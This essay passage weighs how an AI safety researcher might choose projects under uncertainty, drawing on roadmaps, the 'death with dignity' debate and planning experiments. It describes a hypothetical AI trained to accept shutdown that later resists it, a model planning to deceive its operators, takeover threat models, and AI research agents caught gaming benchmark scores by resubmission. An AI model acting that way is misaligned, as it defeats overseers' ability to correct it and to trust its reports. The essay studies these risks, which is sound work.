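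The roadmap depends on three kinds of evidence: tests of whether restrictions would hold against a hostile system, experiments on models that resemble misaligned ones, and tests of ordinary behaviour. If developers notice that one of these isn't working, they can switch to methods they have strong theoretical reasons to trust. This is one way the theory of agency could become valuable even with little time left, provided somebody had already developed it. If developers don't notice the failure, they can't adjust and have to hope that the other defences hold.

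Greenblatt and Larsen think an AI takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome even if a company followed the roadmap. They expect real companies to behave much less reasonably.

### A plan or a playbook

Holden Karnofsky doubts that the field needs a plan in this sense. He thinks a plan suits a situation like starting a company, where people fail by default and must achieve several specific things to succeed. He believes humanity has a real chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the field grows little and makes no surprising discoveries. So he prefers a playbook, a set of actions that each improve the odds.

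His playbook has four parts: alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, successful and careful AI companies, and security against theft. He looks for actions where even a little success helps, more success helps more, and the benefit doesn't depend on the other actions going well. For example, even a loose, voluntary standard could make it more awkward for companies to release models they can't show to be safe. He considers helping AI companies the riskiest of the four, and he disclosed that his wife is president of Anthropic.

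People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, have challenged AI companies to publish their plans. They wanted companies to state their crucial assumptions where others could criticise them, though they didn't expect events to follow a plan. Someone who co-wrote Google DeepMind's main paper on technical safety took a view closer to Karnofsky's, commenting that detailed roadmaps suit projects of up to about ten person-years but not large, complex ones. Another commenter pointed out that the paper proposes using AI to help people oversee AI, but doesn't estimate how likely that is to fail or say what the company would do if it did.

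The strongest challenge to the playbook comes from Nate Soares of MIRI, who argues in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that nearly all AI safety research either assumes away the hardest part of the problem or addresses other problems. He expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities start to work far outside the situations it was trained in but its good behaviour does not.

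Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and they evolved hunger and sexual desire, which helped them reproduce. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Soares thinks that accurate reasoning is useful for almost any goal, so many kinds of training push a system towards it, but nothing comparable pushes the system towards the goals people want it to have. In his essay, an imaginary company uses many games to train its AI to accept being shut down, and concludes that alignment is easy. The system then becomes much more capable and starts to resist shutdown, because being switched off would interfere with its goals.

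If he is right, the filter has a serious weakness, because a method might pass at every level researchers can test and then fail, along with most other methods, at the next. The playbook would also do little good. Suppose survival requires both that ordinary safety measures work and that somebody solves the hard part, and the second has a 1% chance. Increasing the chance of the first from 50% to 90% would then raise the chance of survival by only 0.4 percentage points. Karnofsky's actions are worth much more if each can help without the others.

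Critics reply that evolution had no foresight, while developers can anticipate such problems and change how they train. They also expect weaker systems to appear first and give people some warning. Soares admits that he doesn't expect much more evidence in advance, so people who doubt him now may go on doubting until it is too late. He says he could change his mind if systems passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He doesn't specify the thresholds, so his prediction is hard to test, though it could still be right.

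Soares hasn't become much more hopeful about handing research to AI. In remarks quoted by Zvi, he calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that its Plan A would work as written. He expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the attempt might still help by producing evidence that persuades governments to switch to Plan S.

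### Three projects at three levels

The roadmap's thresholds suggest three levels for the researcher's own choice. She might fill in the table like this:

| | People can check most of the systems' work | Systems can do nearly all safety research, and people can still restrain them | People can no longer restrain the systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection method | Useful for spotting misleading tests | Most useful, because people must decide whether to hand over, but only if models can't hide the signs | Probably fails |
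| Theory of agency | Little use until somebody finishes it | Useful if AI systems can speed up the mathematics and people can check it | Most useful, if people applied it before reaching this level |
| Measurement for regulators | Most useful, because it can warn that the next level is close | Useful if regulators can act within months | Too late |

Each project looks like the best of the three at some capability level, so she can't use the table to choose between them, but she can use it to set deadlines. For example, she should test the detector against models that know about it before anyone uses it to approve a handover. The theory matters most at a level where nobody can go back and correct it, so people would need to be able to trust it before then.

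### Why the weights still matter

To choose, she has to decide how much each possible future counts:

value of a project = sum over scenarios of (probability of the scenario × value of the project in it)

Suppose she considers three scenarios, in which developers have years, months or almost no time to spend on safety. She rates how much each project would reduce the risk, from 0 to 10. All the numbers are invented.

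| | Years | Months | Almost none | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 40% | 50% | |
| Detection method | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4.1 |
| Theory of agency | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Measurement for regulators | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |

Her original table used nine figures for one average future. Repeating it for three scenarios would take 27 figures, plus the probabilities. This version takes nine rough ratings and two probabilities, since the third follows from the others, and she doesn't have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. But the ratings have to mean the same thing in every column, and a 10 for the theory is still a guess about how much it would help.

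The probabilities don't need to be precise either. If she keeps the last two scenarios in the same proportion, the theory ranks first only when she gives the years scenario more than about 33%. She therefore doesn't need to choose between 5% and 15%, but she does need to know whether the probability is nearer to 10% or 40%, and careful people could disagree about that.

A project can also change which scenario happens. By Greenblatt's estimates, the risk is 68 percentage points lower under Plan A than under Plan E. Moving 1 in 10,000 of probability from E to A would therefore avert 68 microdooms, more than three times the theory's figure in the researcher's first table. If the measurement helped persuade governments that an agreement was possible, this could be its main benefit, which her ratings omit. But almost any political project is easy to justify this way, because nobody can check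 a claimed shift of 1 in 10,000.

### Favouring the scenario that needs one's skills

If the researcher raises the probability of the years scenario from 10% to 35% because she likes mathematics, the theory beats the detection method by 3.8 to 3.5. She has changed only one number, and she can defend the change by citing the respected forecasters who are campaigning for Plan A. A software engineer could reason the same way and conclude that only the next six months matter. Both would be giving extra weight to the future in which they are most useful, which is a milder mistake than assuming that this future will happen.

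Companies can also match their plans to capability levels. The Plan C roadmap considers whether the leading company should stop building more capable systems, let its competitors overtake it, and devote all its resources to safety methods for them to use. One objection is that competitors probably wouldn't apply the methods properly. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that a company could find this objection convenient because it favors continuing to build. They also think stopping might look obviously right in hindsight.

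She can protect herself by writing down the probabilities before she rates any projects, or by using those of somebody with different skills. Noting what should change them would also help. For example, she might decide to halve the probability of the years scenario if the US and China haven't begun serious talks by the end of 2028.

A researcher can prepare for an unlikely scenario without pretending that it is likely. Suppose the field has 1,000 people, and the benefit of work on each scenario grows with the logarithm of the number of people preparing for it. If the scenarios are otherwise equally important, the best division assigns people in proportion to each scenario's probability, so 100 of them should prepare for the years scenario even if everyone agrees that it has only a 10% chance. If everyone chose the likeliest scenario instead, nobody would be ready for the others. People whose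 skills suit the unlikely scenarios are the natural choice to work on them.

The argument for specialising in one scenario works only if other researchers cover the rest. If benefits grow logarithmically with the number of people preparing for a scenario, the value of adding one more person is roughly the scenario's probability divided by the number already preparing for it. Suppose the months scenario is four times as likely as the years scenario, and 400 people are preparing for it. A researcher would do five times as much good by preparing for the years scenario instead if 20 people were already doing so, but only a third as much if 300 were. Nobody appears to have published a count of researchers by scenario, so people who say they are specialising are mostly guessing about what their colleagues cover.

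Work for a short scenario has to happen now, while much of the work for a long one can wait until it is clearer that there will be time, which favours working on the detection method first. The theory is a partial exception because if it takes ten years of successive steps, people who wait until they are sure they have ten years may start too late to finish. She could do the first step now, with a deadline, instead of committing the whole decade.

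## Arguments for dignity, virtue and honesty at poor odds

The methods discussed so far help a researcher identify the best project, on the assumption that she will then do it. She may not if she believes that nearly every future ends badly. Yudkowsky's proposal to aim for dignity, which he posted on 1 April 2022 under the slogan "death with dignity", addresses this problem.

### When doubling the chance changes nothing

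Yudkowsky thought the chance of survival was so low that doubling it would take it "from 0% to 0%". Few people can spend years on work that would leave the chance of survival near zero even if it succeeded. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* describes three ways to respond to this problem. People could change their psychology so that tiny chances motivate them, which rarely works. They could change their beliefs and decide that something they can do makes survival likely. Or they could change their goal, as Yudkowsky proposes.

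Adopting a false belief is riskier than changing a goal because beliefs depend on one another. If the researcher persuades herself that she will finish the theory of agency in time, she also has to believe that AI progress is slow, and she will then mislead everyone who asks her how much time is left. She can change her goal to raising the log odds of survival without changing her forecasts.

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, somebody studying a model's internals warns that the system may be planning to deceive its operators, but the managers find sensible-sounding reasons to continue, and everyone dies. He considers this more dignified than a world in which nobody could have given the warning. He also thinks it was more dignified for MIRI to try its research and fail than not to try, because otherwise people would have died not knowing whether a serious attempt would have been enough.

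He wasn't recommending resignation, since accepting death doesn't improve the log odds of survival. But he was working a little less hard than before. He had pushed himself hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, and had partly burned out.

### Which parts were a joke

The title announced the idea as MIRI's new strategy, and in the last exchange an imaginary reader asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke and is told that of course it is. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, explained in a comment approved by Yudkowsky and Soares that only the title and that last answer were jokes, and that the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view and a way of thinking he found motivating. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not tell its staff how pessimistic to be. When Bensinger had surveyed them a year earlier, the five who answered put the probability of disaster between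 66% and 98%.

The "0%" wasn't literal either. Yudkowsky was asking people to be honest about the odds, but he didn't give a number they could compare with their own, and one reader had no idea whether he meant 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00000001. Bensinger said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's figure was one in a billion, and that even 1 in 100,000 was far below his own. The difference matters for choosing work, because doubling a 1% chance of survival averts about 10,000 microdooms, while doubling a one-in-a-billion chance averts a thousandth of one.

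### What a bit is worth

Doubling the odds always adds one bit, but what the bit adds to the probability depends on the starting point:

| Chance of survival before | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

A bit gained when the chance of survival is 50% saves about 17,000 times as many expected lives as a bit gained when the chance is 1 in 100,000. Someone who wants humanity to survive has no reason to value the two equally.

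The argument for counting bits anyway is that they add up. Ten projects that each double the odds would together raise a 0.1% chance of survival to about 51%. The first would add only 0.1 percentage points and the last about 17, but the last would add that much only because of the other nine. A person who judged each project by its immediate gain in percentage points might never start the first one. The argument holds only if other people supply the remaining bits, and Yudkowsky expected a handful of projects to produce a few bits in total.

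Bits become misleading when the researcher doesn't know the odds. Suppose she thinks two worlds are equally likely, one where the chance of survival is 0.01% and one where it is 50%. Project A doubles the odds in the grim world and does nothing in the hopeful one. Project B multiplies the odds by 1.41 in the hopeful world and does nothing in the grim one.

| | Grim world | Hopeful world | Average gain in log odds | Average gain in survival probability |
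|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 0.01% to 0.02% | stays at 50% | 0.5 bits | 0.005 percentage points |
| Project B | stays at 0.01% | 50% to 58.5% | 0.25 bits | 4.3 percentage points |

If she goes by average log odds, she picks A and gives up about 850 times as much chance of survival as she gains. She can avoid this mistake by averaging the probabilities first and then converting the average to bits. Her overall chance of survival is then about 25%, to which A adds 0.0004 bits and B adds 0.31. Log odds calculated this way always rank projects in the same order as probability, so the unit can affect how she feels about a project but not which one she should choose.

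A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found a related problem. An even chance of being in a world with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival gives an overall chance of 0.55%, which is better than a known 0.5% chance. But the average log odds of the two worlds correspond to only about 0.32%, so someone maximising average log odds would prefer the known 0.5%. Although the goal is supposed to keep people honest, it would also give her a reason not to find out which world she was in, because her score would drop from 0.55% to an average of 0.32% once she knew.

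Yudkowsky replied by comparing the situation to betting. If a bet has a 51% chance of doubling the stake and a 49% chance of losing it, a gambler who stakes everything each time has a positive expected return but only about a 0.1% chance of having any money left after ten rounds. Under the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, the gambler stakes 2% of their money each time. *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality* gives the standard argument for that rule, which is that over enough time the people who follow it almost certainly end up with all the money.

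Similarly, Yudkowsky thinks people should collect bits in the short run to raise the absolute probability in the long run. This applies if they expect more chances to multiply the odds later and don't expect any opportunity to add a large amount of probability at once. Project B is such an opportunity, so by his conditions the researcher should take it.

### Assuming a convenient world

The most useful part of Yudkowsky's post is probably his warning against assuming that a scheme will work because everyone is doomed if it doesn't, and this warning doesn't depend on log odds.

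He observes that people rarely make such an assumption only once. They do it each time they meet an unpleasant fact, and they don't keep count. The researcher might assume that AI progress will slow down, that her theory is correct, that a leading company will adopt it, that competitors will follow, and that governments will enforce the result. If each has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

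0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0024, or 0.24%

A plan that looks 50% likely to work in that imagined world has about a 0.12% chance of working in the real one. A dull plan that needed none of the assumptions and had a 1% chance would be about eight times as likely to work. One exercise used a puzzle game to examine whether people make convenient assumptions like these when a problem gets hard.

Yudkowsky criticised this kind of multiplication in Nate Silver's forecast about Trump, and his criticism applies here too. If the first assumption has a 30% chance and each later one has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones hold, then all five hold 12% of the time. Multiplying 30% five times gives 0.24%. She can't tell which figure is right for her until she writes the assumptions down and asks how they depend on one another.

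Yudkowsky also thinks that schemes in unfamiliar fields work much less often than they seem likely to. He says a scheme that looks certain to succeed, even to him, has perhaps a 50% chance, and one that looks 40% likely has no chance at all. The two figures are roughly consistent. If "certain" means 99%, reducing it to 50% means dividing the odds by 99, and dividing the odds of a 40% scheme by 99 leaves a chance of about 0.7%. But a correction that large needs evidence, and he offers no data for it. Someone who applied it to everything would also reject nearly all new research.

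He also expects that if humanity survives, it will be because something turned out easier than predicted and people were ready to use the opportunity. He doubts it will be the particular luck somebody was counting on. People who have spent years acting as if the luck they hoped for were real won't be ready for a different kind, and their schemes may have used up money and trust that others needed.

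She can still plan for a better world than the one she expects. Suppose she gives the hopeful world in the earlier example only a 1% chance, instead of 50%. Project B then adds 0.085 percentage points to the overall chance of survival and project A adds 0.01, so B is still more than eight times as good. It stays ahead until the hopeful world's chance falls below about 1 in 850. A pessimist therefore has good reason to prepare for the possibility that she is wrong. She deceives herself only if she forgets that the hopeful world has just a 1% chance, and starts hiring staff or advising others as if it were the real one.

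### Who should calculate

Yudkowsky tells some people to stop reasoning about expected utility (expected value, with outcomes scored by how much one cares about them) and adds, "It is an art not meant for you." He means people who, when asked about the "consequences" of robbing a bank to help the poor, count only the money the poor would receive and conclude that consequentialism recommends the robbery. These people know that robbery destroys trust and that others may copy it, and they would say so if a friend asked whether the robbery was a good idea.

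The researcher faces a smaller version of this choice when she applies for funding. She thinks the theory has a 2% chance of succeeding and considers telling her funder 20%. Suppose this would raise her chance of getting the grant from 50% to 80%. The theory is worth 20 microdooms in her table, so the added chance of funding is worth 6. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that someone exposes her, and that the scandal would make other safety researchers lose support for work worth 100 microdooms. The expected loss is 10, so the lie does more harm than good. These numbers are invented, and she could easily leave out the risk of exposure. If she refuses to lie, she makes the right choice even if she overlooks that risk.

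Yudkowsky's own argument for honesty is that a statement is evidence only to the extent that the speaker is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. If safety researchers would say there is hope whether or not there is any, their saying so is no evidence of hope. He expects this to matter most if a real opportunity appears, because people who have lied for years will then have to persuade others to act quickly.

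He also offers a reason that depends on pessimism: "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." Someone who expects to fail either way gains nothing by cheating. This reason is least persuasive to people who think their scheme might work, who are also the most tempted to cheat. The argument about evidence is stronger because it applies whatever the odds.

A researcher will find it hard to know whether she should follow the advice to stop calculating, because someone who overlooks indirect harms will probably overlook this weakness too. She could check by listing a plan's consequences and then, on another day, asking herself informally whether the plan is a good idea. If her informal answer includes harms missing from the list, she shouldn't trust her lists.

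### Playing to one's outs

Many readers disliked the language of dying. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, borrowed an alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An "out" is a card that could still save a losing player. A good player who is far behind stops trying to limit the damage, works out which draws could still win the game, and plays as though one of them is coming, while knowing it probably isn't.

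Ladish thinks this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a better mindset. To him, "dying with dignity" suggests a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, and he finds it easier to get up in the morning if he thinks about a good future. He mentions a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. But at least one reader of Yudkowsky's post decided to work on alignment because it made them realise that the experts had no solution. These are single cases. People differ, so Bensinger suggested trying several attitudes and keeping whichever works.

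It is hard to find a case where the two pieces of advice conflict if both are followed exactly as written. Ladish warns against betting on one clever scheme and says people who have no outs should spend their time looking for some. He does allow working on something that must succeed for humanity to survive, even if the other necessary things probably won't happen.

That exception is sound, and it helps separate acceptable assumptions from convenient ones. If humanity survives only in worlds where developers are willing to hold back a dangerous system, the researcher loses nothing by planning for those worlds, because her work can't help in the others. But if humanity could also survive without her theory of agency, she ignores those other ways to survive when she assumes the theory works, and may make them less likely to succeed.

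A card player knows the whole deck, and several commenters on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objected that nobody knows humanity's outs. Suppose that the outs she can think of make up 20% of the remaining chance of survival, and that the other 80% comes from developments nobody has foreseen. A drastic plan makes the known outs half as likely again, but it also starts a public fight that makes the rest 20% less likely. The total changes by

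0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.06

so the chance of survival falls by 6%, although the plan did exactly what she wanted. She would probably never find out about the loss.

Another commenter compared Yudkowsky's approach to tidying a computer program when you don't know where the bugs are. Someone thinking about dignity might improve security at AI companies or train a team that can run large experiments, because both would be useful after many kinds of surprise. Someone thinking about outs is more likely to prepare for one particular surprise. The second approach is better only if she has identified the right surprise, so the two slogans encourage different mistakes even though they recommend the same thing.

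The metaphor also leaves out what a player might have to sacrifice to win. In a card game, the worst win is better than the best loss, so a player loses nothing by trying a desperate move. One commenter pointed out that a very painful measure might be worthwhile for a 2% improvement in the chance of survival but not for 0.02%, and that a player who looks only for the best available out never weighs the pain against the improvement.

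The best argument for keeping "dignity" is that people may be able to judge it more accurately than survival. One commenter explained that two plans can both appear to leave the chance of survival at zero, while one is plainly saner than the other. Dignity then works like a near-term goal. By the earlier formula, if her judgments of dignity have a reliability of 0.6 and her impact estimates 0.12, she selects better projects by dignity as long as its correlation with true impact is above 0.45. Nobody has measured that correlation or how reliably anyone judges dignity. The word would also have to mean something like "a serious attempt at the real problem". If it comes to mean looking calm and respectable, the correlation could easily be negative.

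### Whether the odds are that bad

Karnofsky rejects the premise that the odds are poor, and in *Success without dignity* he puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%, even if the field doesn't grow or make surprising discoveries. He thinks that AI systems of roughly human ability may turn out to be easy to align, and that they could then help align later systems. He considers three common reasons for expecting doom anyway. AI might become far more capable before anyone has aligned the human-level systems, it might be very hard to build human-level systems without giving them dangerous ambitions, or a few misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe despite being outnumbered. He finds each plausible but less than 50% likely.

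He also thinks success usually looks terrible up close. People eradicated smallpox and have avoided nuclear war since 1945, and he doubts that either effort looked competent to those involved. Flawed efforts can still work, just as a bed net with large holes may still prevent malaria.

Yudkowsky would answer that a powerful hostile system will find the holes. Arguments about dignity can't resolve this disagreement, which is about AI, but it affects the choice of work far more than the choice of unit does. Ordinary improvements in standards, security or communication are well worth making if the chance of survival is 10%, where one more bit adds 8 percentage points. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, they are worth almost nothing unless many other things also go right.

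### Virtue as a decision procedure

Dignity is still defined by its effect on survival. Ngo goes further and questions whether researchers should think about effects when they choose their research. He was criticising effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible through evidence and careful reasoning. He suggested that the procedure with the best results might not involve thinking about impact at all. He believes that thinking about it damages people's ability to do excellent research.

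The idea depends on separating what makes a decision good from how a person should make it. A driver wants to arrive safely, but would be less safe if she estimated the chance of a collision at every red light instead of stopping. Likewise, somebody could believe that only outcomes matter and still do more good by being curious, brave and honest than by calculating. Ngo distinguishes this from maximising expected value within a few moral limits, since a person doing that is still calculating most of the time.

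He gives two reasons to distrust calculation. The first is that other people can exploit it. A dictator who keeps a population poor can attract aid and steal it, if the donors don't see the connection. The second is self-deception, because he thinks people can far more easily invent a reason why their actions had good consequences than falsely convince themselves that they are models of courage or honesty.

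A commenter thought the reverse was true. People who behave badly very often believe that they are good, and the commenter's example was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who kept claiming good intentions after a court convicted him of fraud. Bad results can force someone to admit a mistake, which is bearable because well-meaning people can make mistakes. People resist admitting dishonesty more because it reflects on their character. Someone else replied that feedback on virtue arrives sooner, and that anonymous colleagues could provide it.

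AI safety researchers can't observe the consequence they care about, so bad results can't correct them as they do in most fields, where the commenter would have a strong point. Conduct is easier to check, if the researcher describes it precisely enough. She can always persuade herself that she is honest, but she would find it harder to persuade herself that she published a failed experiment within three months when she didn't.

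The main objection comes from Wei Dai, who has written for years about how AI might affect philosophy and strategy. Dai and Ngo argued about it in the discussion of Google DeepMind's interpretability plans, where Ngo was defending curiosity. Dai regards virtues as shortcuts that earlier generations worked out in advance, which served people well when the world changed slowly and they had time to learn from mistakes. AI is a new situation in which people may have only one attempt, and Dai doubts that courage or curiosity involves enough reasoning to find a good strategy. Even Dai's own curiosity, which led to early work on cryptocurrency, may have done more harm than good.

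Ngo disagreed, and asked for an account of the things that have gone best in the world and how careful reasoning about consequences contributed to them. Dai admitted that good examples were hard to find, but offered the game theory of nuclear deterrence, the influence of economics on government policy, and MIRI changing its strategy in response to evidence, although too slowly. Ngo said he should write a similar account for the virtues. Neither had much evidence, and examples picked by the person making the argument would not have settled the question anyway.

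The objection is less decisive if, as Dai concludes in a different discussion, people are "really terrible at strategy". Reasoning about consequences may then produce bad strategies as well, and a researcher who reasons badly might do less damage by following good habits. Dai's preferred remedy is to pause AI development. Failing that, Dai would want strategic advice from AI systems, but worries that they will be worse at strategy than at subjects like mathematics, where feedback for training is quick and easy to get.

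The two positions can be partly combined, because acting virtuously can involve forecasting. An honest person still has to predict whether a true statement will mislead, and a brave one has to judge whether a risk is reckless. But the researcher can't use virtue to choose among her three projects, since she could carry out any of them honestly. If she follows her curiosity, she will pick the theory, which she already wanted to do, and she can now justify that preference as a matter of character. Virtue is more useful for deciding how she reports her odds and when she admits that a project has failed.

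### Pride in pessimism

Each of these attitudes can give people too good an opinion of themselves. People who play to their outs can imagine themselves as heroes with one brilliant move left, and those who share Karnofsky's view can justify whatever they were already doing on the grounds that everything helps a little. Aiming for dignity has two dangers of its own.

One danger is that the person settles for having tried. A critic of the post pictured someone whose mother is starving inside a bank vault. If he only wants to make a dignified attempt to open the door, he may stop at the first respectable one, whereas if he wants to get her out, he will keep searching even if he knows he will probably fail. Yudkowsky made this danger worse by joking that anyone who earns humanity one point of dignity personally earns a hundred.

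The other danger is pride. People who see facing a terrible truth as courageous can feel weak when they become more hopeful, and may examine good news much more suspiciously than bad. Pessimism can also be convenient. Karnofsky suspects that the belief that only a miracle can save humanity is convenient for people who enjoy deep intellectual work and would hate dealing with regulators and public relations, because it implies that such ordinary work can't help. The belief could still be true, and optimism is just as convenient for someone who wants to work at an AI company.

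Bad news by itself doesn't reveal this bias. Suppose the researcher gives humanity a 1% chance, and the next important development will either raise it to 5% or lower it to 0.5%. For her 1% to be consistent, the good result must have a probability of 1 in 9:

(1/9) × 5% + (8/9) × 0.5% = 1%

An unbiased pessimist should therefore expect most news to be bad, and the rare good news to make her much more hopeful. If she were unbiased, the chance of her going through thirty developments like this without once becoming more hopeful would be about 3%.

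At least one pessimist at MIRI has passed a version of this test. In 2014 Soares reportedly thought there was a 5% chance of programming adequate safeguards into advanced AI. According to Bensinger, Soares's estimate of humanity's chances rose above 10% after a conference in Puerto Rico, where cooperation between important figures impressed him. It fell again when the political situation got worse and he decided those people understood the problem less well than he had thought. The researcher could keep a similar record by writing down, before each major result, what would make her more hopeful and by how much.

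## Controlled tests of goals, plans and predictions

Psychologists have run experiments on several habits that the four procedures rely on, mostly with children, students and people playing the role of manager. Experiments can show whether a habit such as recording forecasts helps people in general, which one person's record can't. Since 2024 a few studies have tested AI researchers, some of whom work on safety. None of these studies measures a project's eventual effect on the world, so they provide evidence only about the early steps.

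### Near-term goals on tasks somebody else chose

In *Cultivating Competence, Self-Efficacy, and Intrinsic Interest Through Proximal Self-Motivation*, Bandura and Schunk (1981) studied 40 children who were far behind in arithmetic and had little interest in it. The children taught themselves subtraction from 42 pages of exercises over seven sessions. The experimenters suggested that one group aim for six pages a session and that another aim to finish all 42 by the end, which is the same pace. A third group had no goal. The children with the six-page goal learned faster and became better at subtraction and more interested in it. The distant goal had no demonstrable effect. The children with the near-term goal also judged more accurately which problems they could solve, a rare hint that such goals can improve prediction as well as effort.

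In *The effects of proximal and distal goals on performance*, Latham and Seijts (1999) paid 39 young adults for each toy they made. People with just a distant target earned less than people told only to do their best, while people who also had near-term targets on the way to the distant one earned the most. *The effects of proximal and distal goals on strategy development* reports that teams with both kinds of goal did better than teams with a distant goal alone, partly because they put more work into finding a good strategy and set themselves harder goals. A near-term focus may help even without a specific target. In a doctoral thesis, *Effects of proximity and specificity of goals on performance*, people who focused on the near term kept up their output, while people with a more distant focus slowed down in the middle of the task.

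The two psychologists who ran the toy experiment later gave 96 people a class-scheduling task that they first had to learn how to do. In *The effect of distal learning, outcome, and proximal goals* (2001), people given a specific, difficult target for results did worse than those told to do their best, while those given a specific, difficult learning goal, such as finding a certain number of ways to do the task, did better. Research is closer to this task than to making toys, so the imaginary researcher might do better to aim to find five ways her detector can fail than to aim for a score of 0.95, at least until she knows how to build a good detector.

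Not every result favours the near term. Kirschenbaum, Humphrey and Malett (1981) found that college students on a study-skills course did better with monthly plans than with daily ones, perhaps because daily plans break down whenever something unexpected happens. Epton, Currie and Armitage (2017) pooled 141 papers on goal setting and found that having a goal improved behaviour modestly, by about a third of a standard deviation, compared with not having one. That comparison doesn't show how near the goal should be.

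All these experiments leave out the hardest part of the researcher's problem, which is choosing a project. Bandura and Schunk already knew that working through the pages would teach subtraction, so the link between the near-term goal and the final outcome was close to perfect, and nobody had to decide whether subtraction was worth learning. The experiments are good evidence that a near-term goal will help her work harder and look for better methods once she has a project, but they don't help her choose one.

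### Working for the measure

Goodhart's law has a psychological version, which accounting researchers call surrogation. People know that a measure only stands for something else, but gradually start to act as if it were the thing itself. Choi, Hecht and Tayler studied this in experiments where participants played managers carrying out a company's strategy. In their 2012 paper, people whose pay depended on a single measure of the strategy surrogated more than people whose pay depended on several. In their 2013 paper, people who had helped to choose the strategy surrogated less than people who had not.

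These were short laboratory tasks about business, with money at stake. If the results carry over to research, the researcher has some protection because she chose her own North Star, while an assistant she hires to raise the detector's score has less.

Several measures also worked better than one for AI agents doing safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known problems in small language models, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks for each problem. For all ten problems, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

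A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, they had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score through random variation. A person can do this without noticing. If her detector's score varies by about 0.01 from run to run, the best of five runs will be about 0.012 above its average, and she will be tempted to report that one.

### Splitting an estimate into parts

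MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested whether people estimate a quantity better if they split it into factors and multiply, as the researcher does in her table. They expected this to help only for quantities that are extreme and highly uncertain. When they reanalysed two earlier studies, splitting improved accuracy on nine problems of that kind but not on six others. They then collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten new problems and found the same result. For quantities that weren't extreme and uncertain, splitting often made the estimates worse.

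A project's effect on the probability of catastrophe is both extreme and very uncertain, so this result may support part of her table. The participants estimated quantities with known answers, using parts they knew something about. She may know something about the first two columns, the chance that the work succeeds and the chance that people use it, but she knows as little about how much the risk would then fall as she does about the project's total effect. The experiments also don't test Yudkowsky's complaint about long chains of probabilities, because the participants multiplied quantities rather than the chances of successive events.

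A small survey shows how noisy a single probability estimate can be, even among people who know the subject. Before *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested an AI agent, twelve of its coauthors estimated the chance that the agent would write a paper that met their highest bar. They all had full details of the agent's setup, but not the research questions.

| Estimated probability | Number of coauthors |
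|---|---|
| 10% or less | 2 |
| 20–30% | 5 |
| 40–60% | 4 |
| 95% | 1 |

Using the middle of each band, and 10% for the lowest, gives these estimates a standard deviation of about fourfold in odds. The earlier worked example assumed threefold errors in each factor, which now looks slightly too small. The true error could be larger still, because disagreement between people doesn't measure the mistakes they share.

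### Completion times and imagined failure

In the best-known test of planning, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days, or 48.6 days if everything went as badly as possible. They took 55.5 days, and only about 30% finished by their predicted date. This tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take is called the planning fallacy. If the researcher is as optimistic as these students, her two-week trial will take about 23 days.

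Students knew that earlier work had run late but didn't apply this to their current task. In another experiment in the same paper, some students recalled how earlier assignments had gone and then described how the current one might go the same way. Their predictions were no longer too optimistic on average. Recalling the earlier assignments without connecting them to the current one did not remove the optimism. This is one of the few remedies here that an experiment has tested against what actually happened, and it takes her almost no effort if she has kept dates for her past projects.

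In other studies, people imagined what could go wrong. *Pragmatic Prospection* (Baumeister, Vohs and Oettingen, 2016) reviews research by Oettingen and her colleagues on positive fantasies. Graduating students who often daydreamed about a great job sent out fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less over the next two years. In other experiments, people benefited from imagining the outcome they wanted and then the obstacles to it, but those who began with the obstacles tended to get stuck on them. A researcher who has read a great deal about how AI could kill everyone may be making the same mistake of starting with the obstacles.

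The same research distinguishes daydreams from expectations, and people who thought success likely did better. The students with the highest expectations may simply have had the best prospects, but if expecting success does help, people who are honest about poor odds could be at a disadvantage. Yudkowsky's change of goal might avoid this problem, since someone can honestly expect to raise the log odds of survival while expecting humanity to die, but no experiment has tested whether it does.

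A more formal exercise is the premortem, in which people assume that a plan has failed and explain why. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and found that a premortem lowered their confidence in it more than other ways of criticising it. But nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate. A premortem would presumably make someone who is already too pessimistic even more so.

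### Nine plans that failed

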